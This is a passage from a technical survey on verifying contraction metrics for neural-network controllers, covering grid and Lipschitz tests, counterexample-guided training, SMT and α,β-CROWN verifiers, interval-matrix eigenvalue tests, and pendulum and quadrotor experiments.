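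The proof needs a guaranteed upper bound on L, because an estimate from samples could miss a steep stretch, as the training loss does. Preciado bounds the derivatives of the entries of C, which is enough because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot change faster than the matrix itself. The bounds come from the polynomials' coefficients for polynomial systems and metrics, and from interval arithmetic for a neural metric. The program rounds every number in the direction that makes the check harder to pass.

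The size of the grid follows from its geometry. On a box from −B to B in each of n coordinates, N points per axis are 2B/(N − 1) apart. The worst-placed state is at the centre of a cell, half a diagonal from the nearest point, so τ = B√n/(N − 1). If the true slack is s, meaning that h never exceeds −s, the test is sure to pass once Lτ ≤ s, or

N ≥ 1 + B√n·L/s.

For half-width B = 1, L = 10 and s = 0.1, this gives N ≥ 1 + 100√n:

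| States | Points per axis | Points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 20,449 |
| 4 | 201 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 246 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 318 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Checking the ten-state grid would take more than 300 million years at a billion evaluations per second. Preciado's two-state metrics had a median s/L of 0.0057, estimated by dense sampling. If that ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, the grid would first exceed a billion points at four states.

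Tracking controllers need an even larger grid, because the inequality depends on the state, the reference state and the reference command. For a plant with two states and one command, the grid has five dimensions and 5.8 × 10¹¹ points with the constants above. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) proposed the grid test for learned tracking controllers, and *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) also relies on Lipschitz constants and a grid. To avoid sampling so many points, Harapanahalli and colleagues use interval methods, which bound the inequality over whole boxes at once. The next section covers these methods.

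### The loop between learner and checker

When the grid test fails, the failed points show where the metric needs to improve. Preciado's program trains a metric on 500 random states, runs the grid test, and adds as many as 60 of the worst grid points to the training data, along with five slightly shifted copies of each. It then trains again from the current parameters and repeats until the test passes or it reaches a limit on rounds. This method is called counterexample-guided synthesis. The system's equation stays fixed, so the program learns only a metric, not a controller.

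The loop must finish under three idealised conditions: some metric in the family meets the training margin everywhere, the learner always finds parameters that meet this margin at every stored point, and the margin is at least as strict as the test. Each failure then adds a new grid point, and the failures must stop because the grid is finite. Gradient descent does not guarantee that the loop finishes, and Preciado describes two ways the loop can keep rejecting a metric that is already valid.

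One problem is that training can keep increasing the scale of M without bringing the metric any closer to passing the test. Every term of C is proportional to M, so multiplying M by 3 also multiplies h and L by 3 and doesn't change the test result. For example, if h peaks at −0.02, at a grid point, while Lτ is 0.05, the test fails and the program sets a new training target of 1.3 times Lτ, or 0.065. The learner can meet this target by multiplying M by 3.25, but Lτ then rises to 0.1625 and the next target to 0.21. This can continue forever. To prevent it, Preciado divides h by the trace of M, which cancels the scale.

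The other failure is that retraining stalls when the training margin is smaller than the checking margin. With the same metric and a fixed training margin of 0.01, the loss and its gradient are zero at every state, including the points the checker returns, so retraining changes nothing. Preciado's remedy is to keep the training margin above the current Lτ, although retraining also changes L and may raise the required margin again.

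In both examples, a grid 2.5 times as fine would certify the metric without further training. Preciado shows that the scale chase is possible by constructing a sequence of metrics that follows it, but did not observe an optimiser doing so. The metrics in the main experiments include a fixed term 0.1·I, so the learner cannot simply rescale them.

### What the experiments found

The main test case is the loop from the earlier comparison of metrics, dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², with both coordinates between −2 and 2 and a target rate of 0.4. Preciado ran each configuration from 20 random starting points.

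| Grid | Test function | Training margin | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | h / trace of M | fixed | 1 of 20 |
| 121 × 121 | h / trace of M | tied to Lτ | 0 of 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | h | fixed | 20 of 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | h | tied to Lτ | 20 of 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | h / trace of M | fixed | 20 of 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | h / trace of M | tied to Lτ | 19 of 20 |

The remedies showed no advantage. On the fine grid, the plain version succeeded every time, and the only failure came with both remedies in use. On the coarse grid, tying the margin to Lτ replaced stalls with runaway growth in L, by a factor of up to 9.9 million. The comparison is a weak test of the tied margin because, in the runs with plain h, it never rose above the fixed margin, so those runs were identical with either margin.

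Grid spacing explains the results better. The metrics that passed with both remedies had a median L of 8.6, which requires a margin of 0.20 on the coarse grid and 0.012 on the fine one. Their proven slack was at most 0.056.

Preciado's constant metric from that comparison, diag(12, 1), makes all this training unnecessary and is also a better certificate. It works for rates up to 0.42 with an overshoot of 3.46, while the 19 learned metrics from the last row of the table reached rates between 0.400 and 0.414 with overshoots between 5.0 and 9.3.

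Preciado also tried a damped pendulum, dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂, with both states between −1 and 1 and a target rate of 0.2. The loop certified the system in 19 of 20 runs with the tied margin and in all 20 with a fixed margin. A constant metric exists here too. Adding 0.2·I to the Jacobian and changing coordinates gives a spring with damping 0.6 and stiffness between 0.38 and 0.84. The square roots of these two stiffness bounds differ by 0.30, which is less than the damping, so the constant-metric condition of the previous section holds.

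Checking the condition took much more computation when a small neural network of six tanh units replaced the polynomial metric. On the first test case, the median L among certified metrics rose to 413. With a grid of 64 million points, Preciado certified 13 of 20 runs, but only one of those 13 metrics also passed on the 2001 × 2001 grid. The median check took 11.3 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 0.5 seconds for the polynomial metrics. The bounds on a network's derivatives may overestimate L, so the increase in L does not show that the neural metrics varied that much more.

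The last comparison used a model of two connected electrical generators, whose states are an angle and a speed, and checked the inequality box by box. On the smallest region, with both states within 0.25 of equilibrium, the counterexample loop and a learner that never received a failed point each certified the region in all 20 runs, so the feedback brought no measurable benefit there. A constant metric again certified this region without training.

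No learner succeeded on the middle region, where both states are within 0.5, until Preciado allowed eight times as many boxes. Two of the loop's 20 metrics then passed. These two did need to vary with state, because no constant metric gives any positive rate on that region. The model behaves there like a spring with damping 0.5 and stiffness ranging from 0.024 to 0.854, and the square roots of those two stiffnesses differ by 0.77, which is more than the damping. All runs failed on the largest region, where the stiffness becomes negative at some angles.

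### Turning spare margin into a faster rate

A metric that passes with room to spare certifies a faster rate than the one tested. If every grid value of h is at most −Lτ − η, the argument for the grid test shows that C ⪯ −ηI throughout the region. Since M ⪯ m₂I, it follows that −ηI ⪯ −(η/m₂)M, and therefore

dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2βM − (η/m₂)M = −2(β + η/(2m₂))M.

The certified rate rises by η/(2m₂), and the overshoot stays the same. The spare margin can also compensate for some error in the plant model.

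The gain is usually small. In one of Preciado's polynomial certificates, η = 0.0187 and m₂ = 5.93 raise the rate from 0.4 to 0.4016. In one of the pendulum certificates, the rate rises more, from 0.2 to 0.222, because the margin is larger and m₂ is smaller. The formula is conservative because it bounds M by m₂ in every direction. For diag(12, 1) on the square, η is 0.0825 and the formula gives a rate of 0.403, although the metric certifies 0.42. Repeating the check with a higher β takes more computing time but recovers the difference.

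### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. To check a metric, an engineer writes a formula that is satisfied by any state in the region that violates the inequality. A proof that no such state exists certifies that the inequality holds throughout the region, without requiring a grid or a Lipschitz constant.

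In *Computation and formal verification of neural network contraction metrics*, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2024) train a neural metric and then verify it with such a solver. Their examples include a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a polynomial system and the two-generator model, each with two states and no controller. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tool that applies the same two steps to Lyapunov functions.

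Solvers work with scalar expressions, so the matrix inequality has to be rewritten as conditions on determinants. In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) count 2ⁿ − 1 determinants for each matrix inequality, which is 3 for two states and 1,023 for ten. That count applies to non-strict inequalities. A strict inequality needs only the n leading determinants, but for ten states the largest has 3.6 million terms when written out in full.

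Sun, Jha and Fan report that SMT solvers could not handle the networks in their experiments. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* describes solver-based methods as limited to small networks or particular architectures.

### Comparing distances after one step

Li and colleagues avoid both the determinants and the Jacobian by working in discrete time, where the closed loop is a map from each state x to the next state f(x). They check whether one step brings nearby states closer together:

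|f(x) − f(y)| measured with M(f(x)) ≤ ρ · |x − y| measured with M(x),

for every x in the region and every y in the region that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. Here |v| measured with M means √(vᵀMv), and ρ is below 1. States farther apart are covered because a path between them can be cut into short pieces, each of which shrinks. The proof requires f to be continuous but not differentiable, so it covers ReLU controllers. It also requires a forward invariant region, which the method establishes first with a Lyapunov function.

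The check uses α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier based on branch and bound. For each box of inputs, the verifier computes a linear lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive. If the bound is positive on the whole box, the box passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and checks the smaller boxes. It can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. The search covers both x and the gap y − x, so a two-state system becomes a four-dimensional problem.

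Li and colleagues tested four systems, each with two state variables and simulated in steps of 0.05. The percentages below are the share of each system's verified region of attraction on which they proved contraction.

| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Verification time, neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Van der Pol | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
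| Polynomial | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

Only the pendulum has a controller, and it took at least 70 times as long to verify as any other system. Li and colleagues describe the result as the first certified contraction region for a nonlinear system under neural state feedback. The certificate applies to the stepped model, not to the continuous pendulum it approximates. The advantage over constant metrics may be smaller than it appears in the table, because Li and colleagues compared against one constant matrix per system, taken from a quadratic Lyapunov function, without searching for the best one.

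Both sides of the condition are zero when y = x, so even a slightly loose bound leaves the comparison undecided when y is close to x. An implementation therefore needs a numerical tolerance or a separate argument for very small gaps between x and y, and a certificate should specify which it uses.

### What a rejection means

A failed grid test often means only that the grid is too coarse. At the points it returns, h is above −Lτ but may still be negative, and the inequality holds wherever h is negative. Preciado counts a point as a true counterexample only when a guaranteed lower bound on h is positive.

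If an SMT solver finds a state that satisfies the negated condition, that state violates the condition, but some solvers, including dReal, allow a small numerical tolerance, so the engineer should substitute the state back into the inequality to confirm the violation. If the solver runs out of time, the condition is neither proved nor disproved. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN (2026)*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues, lists three possible results from the verifier α,β-CROWN: "verified", "falsified", which comes with a violating input, and "unknown", when the time or computing budget ran out.

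Even a confirmed violation rules out only the tested metric at the tested rate. Sun, Jha and Fan observed learned controllers that performed perfectly even though the inequality failed at some states. To show that a loop is not incrementally exponentially stable, an engineer needs evidence about its trajectories, such as two stable equilibria in the region or a solution from which neighbouring trajectories keep moving apart.

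## Checking whole regions with interval bounds

An interval method checks the contraction inequality for a whole box of states at once. It computes lower and upper limits that hold throughout the box for every quantity in the calculation, including each entry of the contraction matrix. If every matrix within those limits satisfies the inequality, the loop satisfies it at every state in the box. Unlike a grid check, the method needs no Lipschitz constant. It never accepts a box on which the inequality fails, but it can reject a box on which the inequality holds, because the limits are usually wider than the true ranges.

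Interval bounds rely mostly on two rules of arithmetic. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b lies in [b₁, b₂], then a + b lies in [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂], and ab lies between the smallest and the largest of a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so the two rules together bound it.

### From a box of states to a matrix of intervals

Interval bound propagation first bounds the output of each neuron, one layer at a time. Each layer of the policy multiplies its inputs z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b and applies an activation function. To get a lower bound on Wz + b, the method multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the products and the bias. Swapping the limits gives the upper bound. If the activation function is increasing, as tanh is, applying it to these two bounds gives the limits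 of the neuron's output, which become input limits for the next layer.

The same limits bound the slope of each activation function. The slope of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), increases with x, so it is smallest at the lower limit and largest at the upper limit. The slope of tanh peaks at 1 when its input is zero, so its maximum over the interval is 1 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise the larger of the slopes at the two limits.

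By the chain rule, the policy's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes:

∂π/∂x = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁.

The weights are fixed and the slopes now have limits, so multiplying the weights and slope limits layer by layer, from right to left, bounds every entry of the Jacobian. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems*, multiply this way using one pair of slope limits for all states. For tanh those limits would be 0 and 1, however small the box. Alexander Davydov, in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, takes the slope limits from the box instead, so they tighten as the box shrinks.

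The check also needs bounds on the metric. Davydov writes it as M = NᵀN + εI, where a second network outputs the matrix N and ε is a small positive number, so M is positive definite whatever the weights are. Bounds on N give bounds on M, and bounds on N's Jacobian give bounds on the gradient of each entry of M. Each entry of dM/dt is the dot product of the gradient of the corresponding entry of M with the state's velocity. Bounding dM/dt requires bounds on the policy's output as well as on its Jacobian, because the output affects the velocity.

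Zakwan and colleagues remove the command from dM/dt by letting the metric depend only on combinations of states that the command does not act on directly. For a pendulum driven by a torque, the metric can depend on the angle but not the angular speed.

Finally, bounds on the plant's velocity and Jacobian join the others in

C = MJ + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2βM,

and the result is an interval for each entry of C. Zakwan and colleagues estimate that bounding the policy's Jacobian takes a number of operations proportional to the number of layers times the cube of the layer width, if all layers are equally wide. The cost of one box therefore grows moderately with the size of the network, while exact solvers can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

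### One pass through a small network

The unit mass from the section on the contraction inequality makes a convenient worked example. Its position p and speed v obey dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Let the policy have two tanh neurons:

u = −4 tanh(ξ₁) + tanh(ξ₂), with ξ₁ = (p + v)/2 and ξ₂ = (p − v)/2.

Take the box in which p and v both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The limits follow in order:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
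|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ and ξ₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slopes s₁ and s₂ of the two neurons | 0.961 | 1 |
| k₁ = ∂u/∂p = −2s₁ + s₂/2 | −1.520 | −1.422 |
| k₂ = ∂u/∂v = −2s₁ − s₂/2 | −2.500 | −2.403 |

The coordinates (p, p + v), which worked for this plant before, correspond to the constant metric M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. At a rate of 0.5, the contraction matrix is

C = [[2 + 2k₁, 3 + k₁ + k₂], [3 + k₁ + k₂, 3 + 2k₂]].

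Inserting the limits puts the top left entry between −1.039 and −0.844, the bottom right entry between −2 and −1.805, and the off-diagonal entry between −1.020 and −0.825. The largest possible eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix with entries in these ranges is −0.198, so the whole box is a contraction region with rate 0.5.

The true largest eigenvalue on the box is −0.363, so the bounds lose almost half of the margin. Most of the loss comes from treating the entries of C as independent. The worst case combines the upper limits of the diagonal entries, which require k₁ and k₂ at their highest, with an off-diagonal entry of −1.020, which requires both at their lowest. With slope limits of 0 and 1 instead of 0.961 and 1, the top left entry could be as high as 3, and the check would fail on every box, however small.

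### Turning an interval matrix into a verdict

The last step is to show that no matrix within the limits has a positive eigenvalue. Zakwan and colleagues do this with Gershgorin discs. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies within a distance r of some diagonal entry, where r is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For each row, the test adds the upper limit of the diagonal entry to the largest possible absolute values of the other entries. It passes if no total is positive. In the worked example, the first row gives −0.844 + 1.020 = 0.175, so the box fails this test.

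The theorem of Zakwan and colleagues has a sign error that implementations need to correct. The printed condition subtracts the terms for the plant and the target rate, but their lemma requires adding them. The plant dx/dt = x satisfies the printed condition without any control, although its trajectories separate as exp(t). The condition also includes dM/dt twice, which matters if the metric varies.

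The error affects what their experiments prove. Zakwan and colleagues trained policies for a hanging and an inverted pendulum with the identity metric, M = I, and reached zero loss for both, with a stated rate of 0.5 for the inverted one. But as with the unit mass, no policy can achieve a positive rate under this metric, because the angle's rate of change does not depend on the angle. All 20 simulated trajectories of each pendulum converged to the target, which is encouraging but not a certificate.

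Davydov's test keeps the same worst-case entries but computes an eigenvalue instead of row sums. Let G be the matrix with the upper limits on its diagonal and the largest possible absolute values elsewhere. For any vector v and any matrix C within the limits,

vᵀCv ≤ |v|ᵀG|v|,

where |v| has the absolute values of v's entries. If G has no positive eigenvalue, the right side is never positive, so C ⪯ 0 throughout the box. G is called a Metzler majorant, after the name for matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all nonnegative. This test passes whenever the Gershgorin test does, because the largest eigenvalue of G cannot exceed its largest row sum. In the worked example, the eigenvalue is −0.198 and the box passes.

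Replacing off-diagonal entries by their absolute values discards their signs, so with three or more states, a matrix that satisfies C ⪯ 0 can fail the test. Let v be the vector of n ones. Every entry of −vvᵀ is −1, and its eigenvalues are −n (once) and 0 (n − 1 times), so it satisfies C ⪯ 0. In the majorant, the diagonal entries stay at −1 and the others become +1. Each row then sums to n − 2, so v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue n − 2. The matrix therefore passes the test for n = 2 and fails for every larger n. Harapanahalli and colleagues give this example and note that multiplying the matrix by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large.

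Changing coordinates helps here, because −vvᵀ is diagonal in its eigenvector basis and passes the majorant test there. Shrinking the box does not help, since −vvᵀ is a single matrix with no uncertainty in it.

### Why 2ⁿ corners are enough

Harapanahalli and colleagues compute the worst case exactly. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is a convex function of the matrix, so its maximum over an interval matrix occurs at a corner, where every entry is at its lower or upper limit. An n × n interval matrix has 2^(n²) corners, so a system with ten states has 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

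Almost all of them are unnecessary. Fix a vector v and ask which matrix A within the limits makes vᵀAv largest. This number is the sum of the terms aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ, and each entry can be chosen separately: the upper limit if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and the lower limit if their signs differ. The best matrix therefore depends only on the signs of v's entries, and there are 2ⁿ sign patterns. For a pattern s of plus and minus ones, the matrix is

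A_c + diag(s) A_Δ diag(s),

where A_c holds the midpoints of the intervals and A_Δ holds half their widths. Checking one matrix per pattern gives the exact maximum, a result that Harapanahalli and colleagues take from the mathematician Jiří Rohn. Ten states need 1,024 checks. Reversing every sign in s leaves the matrix unchanged, so an implementation could skip half of them and run 512.

The tests give different results on a three-state matrix with diagonal entries of −1.5 and off-diagonal entries of −1, if every entry may vary by 0.1 in either direction. The table gives each test's upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, so the matrix passes a test if the bound is negative.

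| Test | Work for n states | Unit mass, box of ±0.2 | Three-state matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershgorin discs | n row sums | 0.175 | 0.8 |
| Majorant | one eigenvalue problem | −0.198 | 0.8 |
| Corners | 2ⁿ eigenvalue problems | −0.198 | −0.23 |

For two states the majorant test is already exact, so the corner test can improve on it only from three states upwards.

The number of eigenvalue problems in the corner test doubles with each added state, reaching about a million per box for twenty states and a billion for thirty. A much faster exact test is unlikely to exist. Rohn (1994) proved in *Checking positive definiteness or stability of symmetric interval matrices is NP-hard* that deciding whether every matrix within given symmetric limits is positive definite is NP-hard. Reversing all signs turns that problem into this one.

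Preciado uses a test that needs less computation but can be inconclusive. It performs a version of Gaussian elimination on −C with intervals in place of numbers, and accepts the box if every pivot has a positive lower limit. If the result is inconclusive, the program repeats the elimination after multiplying the matrix on both sides by a fixed invertible matrix. This change of coordinates doesn't affect whether the matrix is positive definite.

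The corner test is exact only for the interval matrix, and making it exact does not tighten the limits on the entries. The test covers every combination of entries within those limits, including combinations that no state of the loop produces.

### Rearranging the inequality before bounding it

Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. If x lies between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always zero. Because of this dependency problem, two formulas that agree at every state can have very different interval bounds.

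Harapanahalli and colleagues exploit the difference. They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, with a a nonnegative constant, and define

G = a(J + βI) + Θᵀ[dΘ/dt + Θ(J + βI)].

(This G is unrelated to the majorant.) The sum of G and its transpose is the contraction matrix C, so C ⪯ 0 if and only if the symmetric part of G has no positive eigenvalue. The corner test can check this directly because it does not require a symmetric matrix.

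Their scalar example shows how much the order of operations matters. Let a = 0 and β = 0.5, and suppose that Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, dΘ/dt between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. The usual form of the inequality is

C = Θ²J + JΘ² + Θ(dΘ/dt) + (dΘ/dt)Θ + 2βΘ².

Here the two terms with J together lie in [−2, 2], the two with dΘ/dt in [−4, −1.5], and the last term in [0.25, 1]. The total lies in [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values, so the check fails.

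The rearranged form is 2G = 2Θ(dΘ/dt + Θ(J + β)). J + β lies in [−0.5, 1.5], and so does its product with Θ. Adding dΘ/dt gives [−2.5, 0], multiplying by Θ leaves that range unchanged, and doubling gives [−5, 0], so the check passes. The bounds are exact here because 2G reaches both ends of the range when Θ = 1.

The first calculation fails because its upper limit of 1.5 requires Θ to be 1 in the terms with J and 0.5 in the terms with dΘ/dt at the same time. The second calculation adds dΘ/dt to ΘJ before multiplying by the outer Θ, so the large negative term can offset the positive one.

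The generalized Jacobian F = (dΘ/dt + ΘJ)Θ⁻¹ is another equivalent form, but it uses the inverse of Θ where G uses only a transpose, and the inverse of an interval matrix is difficult to bound.

Rearranging does not remove every repetition. In the unit mass example, the off-diagonal entry 3 + k₁ + k₂ equals 3 − 4s₁, because the terms in s₂ cancel. The two-step calculation does not use this cancellation, so it gives [−1.020, −0.825] instead of [−1, −0.844]. Davydov avoids some of this kind of looseness by merging any fixed matrix that multiplies the network's output into the network's last layer before computing bounds.

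Linear bound propagation bounds each quantity between two linear functions of the inputs instead of two constants, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. For x − x, it obtains zero. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a version called CROWN, which they found to be a good compromise between accuracy, speed and ease of training.

### Splitting the box

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so a box that fails is usually divided and its parts checked separately. If every part passes with the same metric and rate, the inequality holds on the original box. Davydov's scheme halves a failed n-dimensional box along every coordinate, which gives 2ⁿ parts.

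For the unit mass, the check fails on the larger box with p and v between −0.4 and 0.4, where the majorant's eigenvalue is 0.304. The contraction inequality still holds there by a clear margin, since the true largest eigenvalue is −0.268. After the box is split into quarters, the two quarters in which p and v have opposite signs pass. The other two have to be split again, and in each of them one of the four parts has to be split once more. After 21 checks, 16 boxes of three sizes cover the region, and all of them pass.

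The small boxes are at the corners where p and v have the same sign and are both large in magnitude. The tanh neuron with the larger weight begins to saturate there, so its slope varies most. A uniform partition would need boxes of the smallest size everywhere, for a total of 64.

Preciado compared the box method with a grid test on three metrics for two-state systems, all of which had already passed the grid test. The box method covered the square with 47 to 121 boxes in about 0.04 to 0.12 seconds, while the grid test took about 3 seconds. The advantage shrinks as states are added. On a polynomial system with three states, 11 of 20 learning runs produced a certified metric, and a typical successful check needed about 10,000 boxes. The other nine runs reached the limit of 12,000 boxes.

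General-purpose verifiers can also split on a neuron, treating the cases of positive and negative input separately (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). A ReLU neuron has a constant slope in each case. Splitting alone may not tighten the bounds, because simple bound propagation does not use the condition on the neuron's input elsewhere in the network. The verifier β-CROWN uses adjustable multipliers to include this condition in the propagation.

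Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can make a computed interval slightly too narrow, and a check that accepts any eigenvalue up to exactly zero leaves no room for such errors. Rounding the interval's endpoints outwards, as Preciado does in the grid test, prevents this. Another option is to require the eigenvalues to be below zero by a small margin that exceeds a proven bound on the accumulated rounding error.

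### A pendulum under a learned controller

Davydov tested the majorant method on an inverted pendulum, which falls over without control. The policy has two hidden layers of 16 softplus neurons, and a scaled tanh at its output limits the torque to 4mgℓ, four times the largest gravitational torque. The metric's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, with ε = 0.1.

The training loss adds up the positive eigenvalues of the majorants for all boxes. Zero loss therefore covers the states between sample points, which the losses in the previous section did not. Training began on a small region within 1.8 degrees of upright and at speeds of up to 0.05 radians per second, divided into a 16 × 16 grid of equal boxes. The program enlarged the region each time the loss reached zero, and switched to smaller boxes if the loss did not reach zero within 2,000 epochs. After 20,000 epochs, the certified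 region reached 89π/100 radians, or about 160 degrees, on either side of upright, and speeds of up to 5.33 radians per second.

The certificate proves a weaker property than incremental exponential stability for this region. Davydov sets the rate β to zero in the derivation, for simplicity, and gives no positive rate for the experiment. With β = 0, the inequality is dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ 0, which shows only that displacements measured with M do not grow. For example, the system dx/dt = 0 satisfies it with M = I, but its trajectories never get closer together. Davydov describes the loop as contracting, but the definition used here requires a positive rate.

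The trained networks may well satisfy the stronger inequality. Checking this would take the largest eigenvalue of all the majorants and a number m₂ such that M never exceeds m₂I on the region. If that eigenvalue is −η, with η positive, then the loop has a rate of at least η/(2m₂), by the argument in the previous section that converted spare margin into rate. Training doesn't push η to be large, because the loss is zero as soon as no eigenvalue is positive. Including the term 2βM in the loss, with a chosen β above zero, would avoid this problem, and Davydov notes that the analysis works equally well in that case.

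### A quadrotor with ten states

Harapanahalli and colleagues certified a positive rate for a much larger system, a model of a four-rotor drone. Its ten states are three positions, three velocities, the thrust per unit mass, and the roll, pitch and yaw angles. The four commands set how fast the thrust and the angles change.

Two networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, define the policy and the metric. The policy network outputs a 4 × 11 matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the state with a 1 appended gives the commands, so the policy is a linear feedback law whose gains and offset vary with the state. The metric network outputs the 55 entries on and above the diagonal of Θ.

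The certified region is a box with these limits, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

| States | Range |
|---|---|
| Each position | −10 to 10 |
| Each velocity | −5 to 5 |
| Thrust per unit mass | 2g/3 to 4g/3 |
| Roll and pitch | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Yaw | −90° to 90° |

On this region, the loop satisfies the contraction inequality with β = 0.1, and the metric lies between I and 50I. The lower bound holds by construction because a = 1. The program checks the upper bound by applying the corner test to the interval bounds on M. The loss includes both the rate and the metric bounds, so zero loss certifies both.

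The program divided the region into only 100 boxes by splitting roll and pitch into ten intervals each. Each box spans 4.5 degrees in each of those angles and the full range of the other eight states. Halving the range of all ten states once would have produced 1,024 boxes, and the grid in the previous section needed about 10²⁵ points for ten states.

A partition this coarse is workable partly because the plant's Jacobian depends only on thrust, roll and pitch, so position, velocity and yaw enter the inequality only through the two networks. Training also helps, because a network whose derivatives vary widely with position produces wide intervals and a high loss. This pushes the optimiser towards networks that are easy to bound, which may make the policy less flexible.

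Training started with a box one hundredth of the final size and enlarged it by that amount each time the loss reached zero. The whole run took 10,479 optimisation steps and 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation, on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3070 graphics card. Each evaluation of the loss involved 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 corner matrices for the contraction inequality alone. The number of corner matrices grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but the test is practical at this size because the graphics card can process them in parallel.

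This experiment differs from the pendulum experiment in its bound propagation, the form of its inequality and its eigenvalue test. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not report runs that change only one of these at a time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the increase from two states to ten.

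## Training controllers to meet the condition, and what tests found

Bounding the contraction inequality on whole boxes at every training step takes a lot of computation. Less computationally demanding methods penalise violations at sampled states, restrict the weights so that a matrix inequality always holds, or fix the signs of the weights. Penalising violations at sampled states doesn't guarantee contraction between them. Restricting the weights with a matrix inequality can guarantee contraction, but usually only for a learned model of the plant. Fixing the signs guarantees that the policy reacts in the right direction, which is a weaker property than contraction.

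### Penalties and rewards at sampled states

In 2020 Sun, Jha and Fan trained a policy and a metric network together, with a loss that penalized violations of the inequality at random states. Many policies can reach zero loss, and some track a path much better than others.

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, keep a similar loss for the metric but train the policy by reinforcement learning. They first fit a model of the plant to recorded data and use it to train the metric network. At each step the policy receives a reward of 1/(1 + eᵀMe), where e is the difference between the state and a reference trajectory. The reward is 1 on the reference and approaches 0 far from it. Training alternates between updating the metric and updating the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm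 that limits how far each update moves the policy.

Cho and colleagues' stability guarantee covers only a policy that maximises this reward exactly, and it assumes that some contracting policy exists. Under these assumptions, they prove that the tracking error tends to zero. They also prove that it decays exponentially if the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, is below exp(2λΔt) − 1. Here Δt is the time step and λ is a rate lower than that of the assumed contracting policy. They trained for a rate of 0.5 per second, and one of their robots received 10 commands per second, so γ would have to be below 0.105, but they used 0.99.

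A small change to the proof removes this condition. Let cₖ be one minus the reward at step k, and let Vₖ be the discounted sum of these costs from step k onwards under the optimal policy. The assumed contracting policy shrinks the cost at least as fast as qᵏ, with q = exp(−2λΔt), so Vₖ is at most cₖ/(1 − γq). Since Vₖ = cₖ + γVₖ₊₁,

Vₖ₊₁ = (Vₖ − cₖ)/γ ≤ qVₖ, and therefore cₖ ≤ Vₖ ≤ qᵏc₀/(1 − γq).

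The cost therefore decays exponentially for every γ below 1, but with an overshoot that the original theorem does not allow. For small errors, the cost is close to the squared distance, and the overshoot in distance is about 3 with γ = 0.99 and the figures above.

Even so, the result limits only the distance from the reference. Two trajectories that both start away from the reference can still separate before they converge, as in the earlier examples of ordinary exponential stability. The theorem also does not apply to any particular trained network, because PPO finds only an approximately optimal policy and the training objective includes an exploration bonus that the theorem leaves out.

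The "statistical robustness" in the title refers to a bound on tracking error when the plant model is imperfect. As printed, the bounded quantity is the square root of the summed squared errors over κ steps, divided by κ. This quantity tends to zero as κ grows for any trajectory whose error stays bounded, whether or not the policy contracts. Dividing by √κ instead would give a bound on the root-mean-square error.

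The table gives the accumulated tracking error in simulation relative to the initial error (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

| System | Learned metric in the reward | Same reward with M = I | Sun, Jha and Fan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 states | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.56 ± 0.18 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Planar rotorcraft, 6 states | 7.49 ± 0.84 | 12.7 ± 3.8 | 29.6 ± 6.4 |
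| Landing drone, 6 states | 2.47 ± 0.42 | 2.64 ± 0.48 | 2.63 ± 0.44 |
| Quadrotor, 10 states | 5.55 ± 1.36 | 5.84 ± 1.13 | 6.97 ± 1.72 |

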